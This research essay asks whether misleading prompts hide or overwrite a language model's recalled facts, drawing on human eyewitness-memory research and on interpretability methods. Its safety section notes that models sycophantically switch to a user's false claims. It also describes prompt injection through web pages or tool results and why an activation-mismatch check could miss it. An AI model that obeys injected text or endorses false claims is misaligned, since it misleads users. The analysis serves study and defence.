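# Whether misleading context hides or overwrites a language model's knowledge

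## What it would mean for context to hide or to overwrite knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns facts as well as grammar. A typical model answers Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, but if the question follows a passage stating that the capital is Sydney, the same model will often answer Sydney.

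Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured how often this happens. They gave 31 models a total of 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries. Each prompt made a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the real capital. On average the models answered correctly only about 30% of the time. Little of this was due to ignorance, because without the false statement, models with 1.4 billion or more parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) recalled at least 85% of the capitals. These were open models of modest size, but larger commercial models behave similarly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and found that the models often switched to it.

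If a model answers "Sydney" after reading a misleading passage about Australia's capital, it may have recalled "Canberra" but given more weight to the passage, recalled "Canberra" and then replaced it partway through the computation, or never recalled it. We can't tell which happened from the answer alone.

Following the prompt is often the right thing to do. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a model whose training data ends before the 2026 World Cup final has learned that Argentina are world champions. A prompt reporting that Spain beat them in the final should change its answer. Shapira and colleagues call this in-context updating. They argue that it should be judged by how well supported a claim is when the model reads it, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true. Following the prompt becomes a problem when it contains misleading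 context, which is text that supports a false answer (the planted answer) to a question the model answers correctly without that text. Sydney is the planted answer in this section's example.

### What a prompt can change

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its trained weights, or parameters, without help from the prompt. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt, change with the prompt.

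Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it, so that the list works as a running state, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as

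hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the stream entering the layer, and h′ₗ is the stream after attention has added to it. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so "Sydney" in the passage can affect the position where the model has to produce its answer. The MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, is often what retrieves facts from the weights. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Very roughly, "Canberra" comes from the weights through the MLPs and "Sydney" comes from the passage through attention, and both can end up in the same stream.

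None of these steps changes the model's weights. Training does, by adjusting them to reduce the error between the model's predictions and real text. In a new conversation without the passage, the model outputs "Canberra" again. A misleading prompt therefore cannot erase what is stored in the weights, and the open question is only about the activations in the run that processed the prompt.

Activations can lose information. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They also saw hints that some components delete information by reading it and writing its negative back into the stream. So a model can probably remove an answer it has recalled, but whether a false passage causes it to do so is a separate question.

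### Override, blocked recall and overwriting

In an override, the model recalls Canberra during processing, and Canberra is still in the residual stream near the end, but the model gives Sydney a higher probability at the output.

In blocked recall, the passage interferes before the model retrieves the fact from its weights. The position that should have triggered the retrieval of Canberra carries something else, so Canberra never enters the stream. There is some evidence that this happens. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues (2024) put irrelevant text before questions that models could answer unaided, and that the models disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of cases. An unrelated passage, such as one about medieval poetry, offers no rival answer, so these failures may come from blocked recall. The evidence is not conclusive, because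 a model may also treat any passage as the text it is supposed to answer from.

Context overwrites knowledge if the answer Canberra enters the model's residual stream and a later layer replaces it with Sydney. This removes the recalled answer from the activations but leaves the weights unchanged, whereas overwriting a person's memory would mean losing the original.

A model may respond differently to different questions, and a case can fall between outcomes, such as when a later layer weakens the representation of Canberra without removing it.

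### Availability and accessibility

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem with human memory. People report an event less accurately after they receive false information about it (the misinformation effect), but a wrong report does not show whether the original memory is gone or just can't be retrieved. *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) introduced the terms for this difference. Information is available if it is still in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test.

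Their experiment used 929 high-school students in and around Toronto. The students heard lists of words grouped under category names, such as "weapons" followed by "bomb" and "cannon". At the recall test, half got the category names as cues and half got blank lines. On the longest list with one word per category, the cued students recalled about 35 of the 48 words and the uncued students about 16. Both groups had heard the same list in the same way, so they must have had the same amount in memory when the test began. The words the uncued students missed were therefore largely available but not accessible. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that nobody can infer what is available from what is accessible, though they did not rule out that new material erases some memories.

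The distinction also applies to language models. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to name words from their definitions. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, failed 21 times in a row to produce "unilateralism" and kept answering "isolationism". When told that the word begins with u, it answered correctly in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with none of 20 when it retried without the hint. Across the English items, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by about 50 percentage points over a plain retry. However, the letter also narrows the set of possible answers, and the experiment could not fully separate that effect from helping the model retrieve a word it already knew.

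When the prompt contains a falsehood, a change of wording can similarly affect whether the model gives the true answer. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B prompts that stated a false capital. When an ordinary question followed, the model gave the true capital in 0% of cases. When they kept the false statement but replaced the question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", it gave the true capital in 95%.

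For a model, though, an answer might be available in the weights or in the activations. Canberra is always available in the weights. In the activations of a given run, it may be available throughout (override), never (blocked recall), or only for a while (overwriting). Telling these three cases apart requires a way to see or change the activations.

### Reading and altering activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), proposed fitting one at every layer without changing the network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later probe by Bürger and colleagues that separated true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B.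 The signal faded in later layers. Either the model had discarded the information or it had encoded it in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect, and a probe alone cannot distinguish the two. Barez and colleagues warn that even a successful probe may be detecting leftover information that no later part of the model uses.

The logit lens reads a provisional answer from an intermediate layer by converting the residual stream there into token probabilities, which the model normally does only after the last layer. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to compare the true capital with the planted one at each layer, and the two separated decisively only in the second half of the network. The lens detects only information already in the form of a next-word prediction, so this result doesn't show what happened in earlier layers.

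Activation patching tests cause and effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as replacing some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". If copying one layer's activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the output towards "Paris", those activations were enough to produce that answer.

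For misleading context, the natural patch copies activations from the run without the passage into the run with it. This shows by which layer the damage has happened, but it cannot show that Canberra survived, because a patch from a late layer of the clean run brings Canberra with it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) adds that patching one component at a time generally cannot reveal whether its effect would hold if another component changed. The paper tested this directly for one well-studied pair of components in the small model GPT-2 and found that the effect barely changed, so this limitation is not always serious.

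Steering adds a direction to a model's activations or subtracts one from them. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) studied models under pressure from other models to give a wrong answer. It computed a direction by subtracting the average activations without pressure from the average activations under pressure. Because this direction is averaged over many questions, it doesn't contain the answer to any particular one. If subtracting it late in the network makes the model name Canberra as Australia's capital, the activations probably already contained that answer.

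### What each outcome predicts

The table assumes that the passage is still in the prompt. The column for later answers assumes a follow-up question that rules out Sydney.

| | Later answer | Probe reading of the answer | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Canberra, well ahead of Melbourne or Perth | Canberra remains readable up to the last layers | Subtracting the passage's influence late brings out Canberra |
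| Blocked recall | A guess among plausible cities, unless a new cue prompts recall | Canberra appears at no layer | Late subtraction brings out no particular city; cutting off the passage early restores Canberra |
| Overwriting | Canberra only if the replacement does not happen again | Canberra appears in middle layers, then gives way to Sydney | Late subtraction fails; disabling the layer that does the replacing restores Canberra |

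Later answers are the weakest of these tests. Each new question starts a new computation with the weights intact, so a model that overwrote Canberra while answering one question may retrieve it for the next. If the experimenter removes the passage, all three accounts predict that the model will answer Canberra.

Probes do better, but their results depend on how researchers train them. Researchers train a frozen probe on neutral prompts and apply it unchanged to misleading ones, whereas they retrain a refitted probe on the misleading prompts. If the passage only shifts Canberra to a different direction in the activations, the frozen probe will miss it and the refitted probe may find it. A frozen probe's failure is therefore weak evidence for overwriting, but the way it fails is informative. On questions with four options, Kumarappan and Mujoo interpret a fall in accuracy towards chance, 25%,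 as a sign that the signal for the right answer has degraded. Accuracy below 25% means that the direction that used to indicate the right answer now indicates the wrong one. Even then, the right answer could still be encoded in a part of the activations that the probe does not measure.

### Why the difference matters

Three problems in AI safety depend on which account is correct. One is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can trust its ordinary answers. One hope is to read the truth from the model's activations. Under override, this could work even while the model says "Sydney". Under overwriting, it could work only at layers before the replacement. Under blocked recall, it would fail because the activations in that run would not contain the truth.

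In factual sycophancy, a model endorses a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. If the model has the correct answer in its activations but outputs the user's answer, developers can try to train it to report the answer it recalled. If the user's claim prevented that recall, the model has no better answer to report when it responds, so developers have to reduce how strongly unsupported claims affect what it retrieves.

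In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model will read, such as a web page or the result of a software tool, to change what the model does or says. When the injected text is false, a defender might check for disagreement between the model's internal state and its output. Under blocked recall, this check would find no disagreement, because the internal state and the output would both favour Sydney. The defender would have to keep the text away from the model, or ask the question again without the text and compare the answers.

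## Experiments on human memory after false information

In the 1970s, psychologists studying eyewitnesses began to ask whether false information removes a memory or only hides it. A person who sees a road accident often hears more about it afterwards, from other witnesses or through the wording of police questions, and some of what they hear is wrong. If they later repeat the mistake in court, it matters whether a better question could still bring out what they saw.

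### The stop sign and the yield sign

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) set the pattern for most later experiments. The researchers showed 195 students 30 colour slides of an accident, each for about three seconds. In the slides a red Datsun drives up to a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and the rest saw a yield sign.

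The students then answered 20 questions. One asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" or, in the other version, at the yield sign. The question was about the other car, so it presupposed that the sign was there. For 100 of the students, the question mentioned the wrong sign.

After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, the students looked at 15 pairs of slides and tried to pick the one they had seen from each pair. Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75% picked the correct slide, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, so the misled students did worse than chance.

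The 34-point gap overstates the harm because the comparison group had encountered the right answer twice. A follow-up with 90 people added a group whose question mentioned only "the intersection". In that group, 19 of 30 people chose correctly (63%), compared with 13 of 30 in the misled group (43%), so the false information lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

Loftus and colleagues ran the follow-up mainly to check whether people remembered the true sign but gave the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. After the test, they explained the purpose of the study and asked everyone which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had picked the wrong slide, only two said they had seen a stop sign but read about a yield sign.

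Misleading questions also had more effect when they came later. In an experiment with 648 students, 46% of misled students chose correctly if the misleading question came straight after the slides, but only 31.5% if it came just before the test, averaged over delays of 20 minutes to a week. Loftus and colleagues suggested that a weaker memory is easier to alter. That is plausible, but people also more easily recall false information in place of a weaker memory, even if that memory is unaltered. After a few days, many people also have no memory of the sign. Students who read nothing about a sign were guessing by the second day.

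Another possibility was that people had never noticed the sign, in which case the question only filled a gap in their memory. To test this, the researchers asked 90 people to fill in a diagram of the scene right after the slides. Overall, 45% drew or named the correct sign, and more than half did so when the diagram included a car at the junction. So about half of them, and perhaps more, had noticed the sign.

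### Replacement and coexistence

Two hypotheses could explain these results. According to the replacement hypothesis, the yield sign overwrites the stop sign in memory. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, call this destructive updating. According to the coexistence hypothesis, the person keeps both memories, but the newer one prevents them from retrieving the older one. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, replacement makes the original memory unavailable, while coexistence leaves it available but inaccessible.

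Loftus became known for the replacement view. It was controversial because, as Loftus and Hoffman (1989) recall, textbooks of the time taught that stored memories are permanent and that people forget because retrieval fails.

The 1978 paper conceded that its data could not show whether the false information had replaced the original memory or the two coexisted. Nobody can prove replacement, because a witness who fails to recall the stop sign might still recall it with a cue that nobody has tried. For the same reason, a failure to recall cannot refute coexistence. But if a witness does recover the original memory, replacement is false for that witness, which is why later researchers put so much effort into reversing the effects of misinformation.

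### The objection of McCloskey and Zaragoza

Replacement and coexistence share the assumption that the falsehood affects the original memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza challenged it in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985). They argued that misled people could score worse on the usual test even if the falsehood had not affected anyone's memory of the event.

People saw slides in which a repairman came to an office to mend a chair and stole $20 and a calculator. One slide showed a tool, such as a hammer. Each person then read an account of the event, which mentioned a screwdriver for the misled group and only "a tool" for the control group. On the standard test, the kind Loftus and colleagues used, both groups choose between the hammer and the screwdriver.

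Suppose 40% of people remember the hammer at the test. The other 60% have forgotten it or never noticed it. In the control group, this 60% guess and half guess right, so the group scores 40 + 30 = 70%.

Now suppose that the misled group remembers the hammer just as well. Again 60% have no memory of it, but they have read about a screwdriver and have no reason to doubt it. If half of them choose the screwdriver for that reason, only the remaining 30% guess, and 15% guess right. The misled group then scores 40 + 15 = 55%, which is 15 points lower than it would have scored without the falsehood, even though no one's memory of the hammer was lost.

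More generally, let *m* be the share of people who remember the original and *a* the share of the others who accept the false item. Then

control score = *m* + (1 − *m*)/2

misled score = *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)/2

These formulas can account for the 1978 follow-up results without assuming that the false information impaired memory. A control score of 63% implies that about 27% of people remembered the sign, and the misled score of 43% follows if a little over half of the rest accepted the false one. These figures are rough because each group had only 30 people, but they show that the standard test can establish little about memory. The questions at the end of that study don't help either, since a person who had forgotten the stop sign would sincerely report a yield sign.

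McCloskey and Zaragoza also thought that some people remember both items but choose the screwdriver because they trust the experimenter's account more than their own memory. This would further lower the score in the misled condition, again without any loss of memory.

Their solution was the modified test, which offers the original item and a new one but leaves out the misinformation. People who saw a hammer and read about a screwdriver choose between a hammer and a wrench. Someone who accepted the screwdriver can't choose it and has to guess, like someone in the control group who forgot the hammer. In the example above, both groups score 70%. If the misinformation damaged the memory of the hammer, by erasing it or making it inaccessible, the misled group should score lower.

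Misleading information did not reliably lower accuracy on the modified test in McCloskey and Zaragoza's six experiments. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) gives average scores of 74.5% for the control groups and 71.5% for the misled groups. None of the six differences was statistically significant. The same materials produced the usual large effect on the standard test. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misleading information neither erases the original memory nor makes it harder to reach.

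The same method carries over to language models, since an experimenter can leave the planted answer out of the options.

### How much the modified test misses

Guessing makes the modified test less sensitive to memory loss. In the earlier example, 40% of the group remember the hammer. If the falsehood destroyed the memory in 10% of the whole group, 30% would still remember and 70% would guess, so the misled group would score 30 + 35 = 65%, compared with 70% for the control group. The 10-point loss would appear as a 5-point difference because half of the people who lost the memory would guess correctly. An experiment needs many participants to detect a difference that small. By the same reasoning, the average gap of 3 points in McCloskey and Zaragoza's data could reflect memory loss in 6% of people, although it could also be chance.

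In 1985, Loftus and colleagues replied mainly by questioning the sensitivity of McCloskey and Zaragoza's test. They described an undergraduate thesis by William Benzing, who repeated the procedure but let people divide points among several options. A person who was fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and three other tools 10 each, while someone with no idea would give all four tools 25. This separates knowledge from luck better than a single choice between two items. Misled people did worse than controls even when the false item was not an option. However, the difference was much smaller than on the standard test, and Loftus and colleagues accepted that a substantial part of the usual effect probably came from people who had no memory of the original and tended to choose the item they had read about.

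They also argued that the test cannot detect a memory that mixes the two sources. In earlier work by Loftus, people saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. When they picked the car's colour from a wheel of 30 strips, some chose blue, but others chose a bluish green that was in neither the slides nor the text. A test that offers only a hammer and a wrench does not allow a blended answer. McCloskey and Zaragoza replied that people might remember both colours and deliberately pick something in between. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people were so sure of their blends, but that is weak evidence, since people can be sure for many reasons. Blends are also easier to imagine for colours than for tools.

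Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, found a different weakness in the modified test. A person who doesn't remember the original item can still pass by knowing that the new item was not in the slides. To separate the two kinds of knowledge, they asked 72 Stanford students about each item individually. A student who had seen a can of Coke and read about a can of 7-Up had to say whether each of Coke, 7-Up and Sunkist had been in the slides.

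| | Control students | Misled students |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the original (Coke) | 65% | 43% |
| Rejected the new item (Sunkist) | 76% | 76% |
| Rejected the item in the false account (7-Up) | – | 38% |

Misled students were much worse at recognising the Coke but just as good at rejecting the Sunkist. This would explain why a choice between Coke and Sunkist shows so little harm. 19% of misled students said they had seen both the Coke and the 7-Up, about twice the rate at which control students accepted the original along with a new item. For these students, at least, the newer memory does not seem to have replaced the older one.

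McCloskey and Zaragoza countered that a student who had forgotten the Coke for ordinary reasons, but remembered the 7-Up, might reject the Coke by assuming there was only one can. Tversky and Tuchin thought this unlikely in a cluttered office. If misled students had reasoned this way, they should also have rejected the Sunkist, the new item, more often than controls, and in Tversky and Tuchin's data they did not. But Robert Belli, who ran a similar yes/no experiment in the same year, found that misled people did reject the new item more often than controls. The yes/no results therefore favour some real impairment of memory but do not rule out McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanation.

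Recall tests gave McCloskey and Zaragoza more support. In an experiment they published with Jamis in 1987, some people saw a can of Coke and then read about a can of Planter's peanuts. The test asked people to name the soft drink, which meant they had to recall the brand themselves and could not succeed just by rejecting a new item. Misled people recalled the original about as well as controls did. This counts against the idea that the modified test hides a large memory loss, though asking for a soft drink may have helped people by ruling out the peanuts.

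### Slower answers with equal accuracy

Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989), in *Creating new memories that are quickly accessed and confidently held*, used response times to look for harm that accuracy did not reveal. They ran two experiments with 542 students in all, using the office theft. On the modified test, they confirmed that students were as accurate on items about which the text had misled them as on control items, at 68% against 64% in one experiment and 64% against 63% in the other. But students took longer to answer on the misled items, whether or not they answered correctly.

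The misinformation evidently had some effect, but the delay has more than one explanation. The memory of the screwdriver may interfere with the memory of the hammer, making the hammer slower to recall. Loftus and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Lewis and Anderson, in which people who had learned made-up facts about Napoleon took longer to confirm true facts they already knew about him. Alternatively, a student who remembers only the screwdriver may be puzzled not to see it among the answers and hesitate before guessing. That student could have forgotten the hammer before reading the misinformation, so the delay is compatible with McCloskey and Zaragoza's position that the misinformation caused no memory loss.

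Response times on the standard test were more informative. If misled students remembered both tools and weighed them against each other, they should have been slow to choose the screwdriver. Instead, they chose it about as quickly and confidently as people give correct answers from real memories. This suggests that few of them were knowingly overruling what they had seen, which fits the result of the 1978 follow-up. The evidence is not conclusive, because a fast average could still include a minority who answered slowly.

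### When impairment appears

By 1994, there were enough experiments with the modified test for Payne and colleagues to pool 44 comparisons. Only 14 showed a significant effect individually, but over the whole set misled groups scored 71.7% and control groups 75.8%, a difference too consistent to be chance. Under the simple guessing model above, these scores imply that about 52% of people in the control groups remembered the original, compared with about 43% in the misled groups. The false information would then have prevented about one in six of the people who would otherwise have remembered the original from doing so.

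The effect was larger where the control group scored higher. Control groups averaged 81% in the comparisons with a significant effect and 74% in the others. This makes sense, because a falsehood cannot damage a memory that people never formed. McCloskey and Zaragoza's control groups mostly scored in the 70s, so about half of their participants had no memory of the item to damage. Chance can also produce this link, since an unusually high control score widens the gap. But chance should produce about as many large gaps in the opposite direction, and Payne and colleagues found very few of those.

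Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, report that earlier experiments with the modified test tended to show harm when the item was central or conspicuous in the scene and the test came three to seven days after the event. They mostly did not when the item was at the edge of the picture and the test came within half an hour. Ceci, Ross and Toglia, who tested children at least a day later, found gaps of 16 points in two experiments.

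It is hard to say how much of this is due to the delay, because researchers who plan a long delay usually also make the material more memorable so that people aren't just guessing by the end. In one set of experiments, Belli and other colleagues showed each slide for five seconds before a long delay and for 0.3 seconds before a short one. The results are also mixed. In 1991, Carla Chandler, using different materials, found gaps of 5 to 11 points when she tested people within a single session, but almost none when she tested them a day or more later. Interference that fades like this is hard to explain if the original memory was destroyed.

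Belli and colleagues suspected that the modified test also missed an impairment because it could have helped people overcome it. Someone who thinks of the screwdriver first may stop there if it is an acceptable answer. If it isn't, they keep searching their memory and may recall the hammer, which would explain slower answers with no loss of accuracy. So the researchers used recall tests, warned participants that the written account contained errors, and invited them to write down both items if they remembered both.

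Their third experiment, with 288 students, had the best controls. Students recalled the original item in about 36% of cases when the account had not misled them and in 25% when it had. To check whether guessing explained the difference, the researchers also asked about items they had left out of the slides. Students guessed the relevant answers about 7 or 8% of the time in every condition. The items were peripheral and the delay was short, conditions in which the modified test had usually shown no effect.

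The same data show that the two memories can coexist. When misled students recalled the original, they also wrote down the false item about two-thirds of the time. The experiment cannot show whether the students who recalled only the false item had lost the original or could not retrieve it.

### Remembering an item but not where it came from

People can also make source misattribution errors, in which they remember an item but forget where they encountered it, and so believe they saw something they only read about. They remember a screwdriver, which the text did mention, but mistakenly think it was in the slides.

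Belli and colleagues measured how often 77 high-school students said they had seen a false detail in a set of slides after reading it in a story. The test asked separately what had been in the slides and what had been in the story, and the instructions clearly warned that the story contained false details. Students reported false details from the story 103 times, and in 33 of those cases (32%) they said they had seen the detail in the slides. Some of these answers could have been guesses, but students gave the false detail for 21% of the slide questions when they had read it and for only 6% when they had not.

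Source misattribution differs from the acceptance in McCloskey and Zaragoza's example. A person who accepts the screwdriver may know that it comes from the written account, and trust the account because they have no memory of their own. Zaragoza and Koshmider gave the example of a witness who has forgotten the stop sign, remembers a report that mentioned a yield sign, and testifies to a yield sign because they believe it was there. Such a witness might sound confident without any sense of having seen the yield sign. So the fast, confident answers that Loftus and colleagues recorded in 1989 show that people believed the false item, but not that they remembered seeing it.

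Neither process requires damage to the original memory. A person can misattribute the screwdriver and still remember the hammer, as may have happened with the students who reported seeing both Coke and 7-Up. A warning that the account is unreliable should do a lot to correct someone who only trusted it, but less to correct someone who believes they saw the screwdriver themselves. In the experiment with the high-school students, many errors persisted despite a clear warning.

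### What the debate settled

Researchers on both sides of this debate agreed that false information makes people's reports less accurate. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants. The average effect is substantial, at about 0.74 standard deviations, but it varies widely between studies. Warnings given after the misinformation reduce it. The paper attributes the effect to a mixture of changes in memory and strategic choices about what to report, and suggests that it may be several related phenomena rather than one.

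McCloskey and Zaragoza were right that a wrong answer on the standard test is not evidence of a lost memory. Even their critics came to accept that many wrong answers come from people with no memory of the original. But the pooled results and later recall experiments contradict their stronger claim that misinformation does not impair memory at all. It does impair memory, though much less than the original test suggested.

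Researchers have not settled whether impaired memories are gone or only inaccessible. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, revisited the question in *The misinformation effect* (2026) with a new version of the 1978 study. Participants watched a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct traffic sign less often than controls. The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants had four options and placed points on their answers, so a wish to please the experimenter can explain at most part of it.

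Wiechert and colleagues then reversed the order, so that people met the misleading version before the true one. If misinformation affects answers because its memory is more strongly activated, it might be expected to do so in this order too. If it works by overwriting or blocking whatever came before it, it should have no effect when the true version comes last. The team found no misinformation effect, which favours overwriting or blocking, but they caution that the order itself may have produced the result. Even if it did not, the experiment does not distinguish overwriting from blocking, which the 1978 paper had also left unresolved.

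Loftus and colleagues doubted in 1985 that any experiment could show whether false information hides or overwrites a memory, since researchers could not look inside people's heads and had to rely on what people reported. They recommended studying the reports instead. Two of the obstacles are smaller with a language model. An experimenter can ask the model the same question with and without the false passage, starting afresh each time, to identify questions it can answer unaided. This removes most of the uncertainty about whether the model knew the original answer. Researchers cannot run the same check on a witness who has already read the false account. The experimenter can also record the model's activations while it reads the false passage.

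## Retrieval inhibition and the recovery of human memories

If false information leaves a memory intact but inaccessible, something must be preventing its recall. Much of the evidence about possible causes comes from word-list experiments that don't involve false information. They show that people can lose access to one memory by recalling a related one.

### Forgetting caused by remembering

In *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) asked 36 students to study 48 words, six from each of eight categories, with each word shown beside its category, as in "Fruit Orange". The students then practised recalling half the words from half the categories, three times each, given the category and the word's first two letters. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, they were shown each category name and had 30 seconds per category to recall all the words they had studied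 from it.

They recalled 73.6% of the words they had practised, 48.4% of the words in categories they had not practised at all (the baseline), and only 37.5% of the unpractised words in the practised categories. A student who had practised "orange" was less likely to recall "banana" than a student who had practised no fruit. Both had studied "banana" for five seconds, so the practice must have caused the difference. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting.

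The effect is common. Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues pooled 512 samples in *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval* (2014) and found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations. In the samples that reported recall as a percentage, recall was about 9 percentage points lower for the related words than for the baseline words.

### Blocking and inhibition

One explanation is blocking. Practice strengthens the link between "fruit" and "orange", so "orange" comes to mind first when the student later tries to list fruits, and it gets in the way of "banana". The simplest mathematical version makes the chance of recalling a word depend on its share of the total strength attached to the cue:

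P(banana, given "fruit") = strength of fruit–banana ÷ total strength of all fruit links

Suppose six fruits each have a link strength of 1. The chance of retrieving "banana" on one attempt is 1/6, or about 17%. If practice doubles the strength of three other fruits, the total rises to 9 and the chance falls to 1/9, or about 11%, even though the link to "banana" still has a strength of 1.

The other explanation is retrieval inhibition. When a student tries to recall "orange", other fruits such as "banana" also come to mind, and the student has to suppress them. If the suppression lasts, "banana" itself becomes harder to retrieve. Neither explanation involves erasing the memory. A different cue should get around blocking, but an inhibited memory should be hard to retrieve with any cue until the inhibition wears off.

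Some of the results in 1994 already favoured inhibition. Practice raised recall of common and uncommon category members by the same 25 points, and the gains did not differ reliably as a proportion of baseline. Under the formula above, recall of their unpractised neighbours should then have fallen by about the same proportion. Instead, it fell by 28% of baseline for common words and 15% for uncommon ones. Inhibition can explain this, because common words intrude more during practice and need more suppression. However, later researchers did not reliably reproduce the difference.

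Rereading gives better evidence. If students see "Fruit Orange" again instead of having to recall it, they remember "orange" better, and blocking predicts that they will remember "banana" less well. In the 17 samples that Murayama and colleagues found, the average effect was only 0.07 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

Blocking nevertheless accounts for part of the usual effect. When people can recall the words in any order, they tend to produce the practised ones first, and these can block the rest. When experimenters controlled for this, for example by asking for the words one at a time, the average loss was 4.5 points, compared with 10.9 when they did not.

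### Testing a memory with a new cue

Anderson and Spellman (1995), in *On the status of inhibitory mechanisms in cognition*, used independent cues to separate inhibition from blocking more directly. People studied "blood" and "tomato" as red things and "radish" and "cracker" as foods, then practised "red–blood". Because a radish is also red, it might compete with "blood" during practice and need suppressing. At the test, people had to recall "radish" from "food", a cue they had not practised. Blocking would not impair this recall, because practice had not strengthened the link between "food" and its other members. People still recalled "radish" less often, and Anderson and Spellman concluded that inhibition must be involved.

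This result has proved hard to reproduce. Camp, Pecher and Schmidt, in *No retrieval-induced forgetting using item-specific independent cues*, found no such forgetting in four experiments. Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014), in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, found the ordinary effect in students and again in people recruited online, but not when using Anderson and Spellman's procedure. Murayama and colleagues pooled 67 samples and did find forgetting with independent cues, but the effect was only 0.16 standard deviations.

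Even that small effect may not come from inhibition, because people can supply their own cues. *Are independent probes truly independent?* (2009) reports experiments in which people studied a word together with a partner word, such as "rope". Studying the partner word helped them later recall the other word from its category, even though the partner word did not appear at the test, so they had evidently thought of it themselves. If people in Anderson and Spellman's test also supply their own cues, they may silently return to a practised category, and blocking could then explain the result.

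Jonker, Seli and MacLeod, in *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context*, propose an explanation without blocking or inhibition. They argue that people's mental context changes when they stop studying words and start recalling them. On this account, the word "fruit" at the final test reminds people of the practice session, where "banana" never appeared. A category they did not practise can only remind them of the original study session, so its words are easier to recall. In support, Jonker and colleagues produced forgetting without retrieval practice by having people do an imagination task between studying the words and rereading some of them. This impaired recall of the words they had not reread.

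Evidence from the brain favours some form of active control. Hulbert and Anderson (2020), in *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, cite work in which temporarily disabling rodents' prefrontal cortex abolished retrieval-induced forgetting. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, describe brain scans in which the activity pattern of a competing memory grew weaker as people practised the target. But they caution that such signals are not unique to inhibition and regard the mechanism as still in dispute. Potter, Huszar and Huber (2018), in *Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval?*, doubt that behavioural data alone can distinguish inhibition from interference. Inhibition probably contributes to the forgetting, but the behavioural evidence for inhibition is much weaker than the evidence that the forgetting occurs.

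### From word lists to false information

Misinformation attaches a new answer to an old question. The fruit experiments do not do this, but Hulbert and Anderson's experiments come closer. Their 32 students learned pairs such as "moss–north", and later learned a second list in which "moss" went with "damp". The students practised recalling "damp" up to 12 times and then had to recall the first answer. Practice on the new answer made the old one harder to recall, with average forgetting of 17% when the cue was "moss" and 12% when the cue was "direction" and the letter N. A single practice trial was enough to produce the effect.

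In a second experiment, some students only reread "moss–damp". Hulbert and Anderson report that rereading did not make "north" harder to recall from the independent cue, whereas retrieval practice did. However, the statistical test that compared the two groups directly was not significant, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than these results suggest. If the difference is real, it matters for misinformation, because witnesses usually read or hear a false detail rather than practise recalling it. A witness who read about a screwdriver would begin to suppress the memory of a hammer only when first recalling the screwdriver, perhaps in answer to a question.

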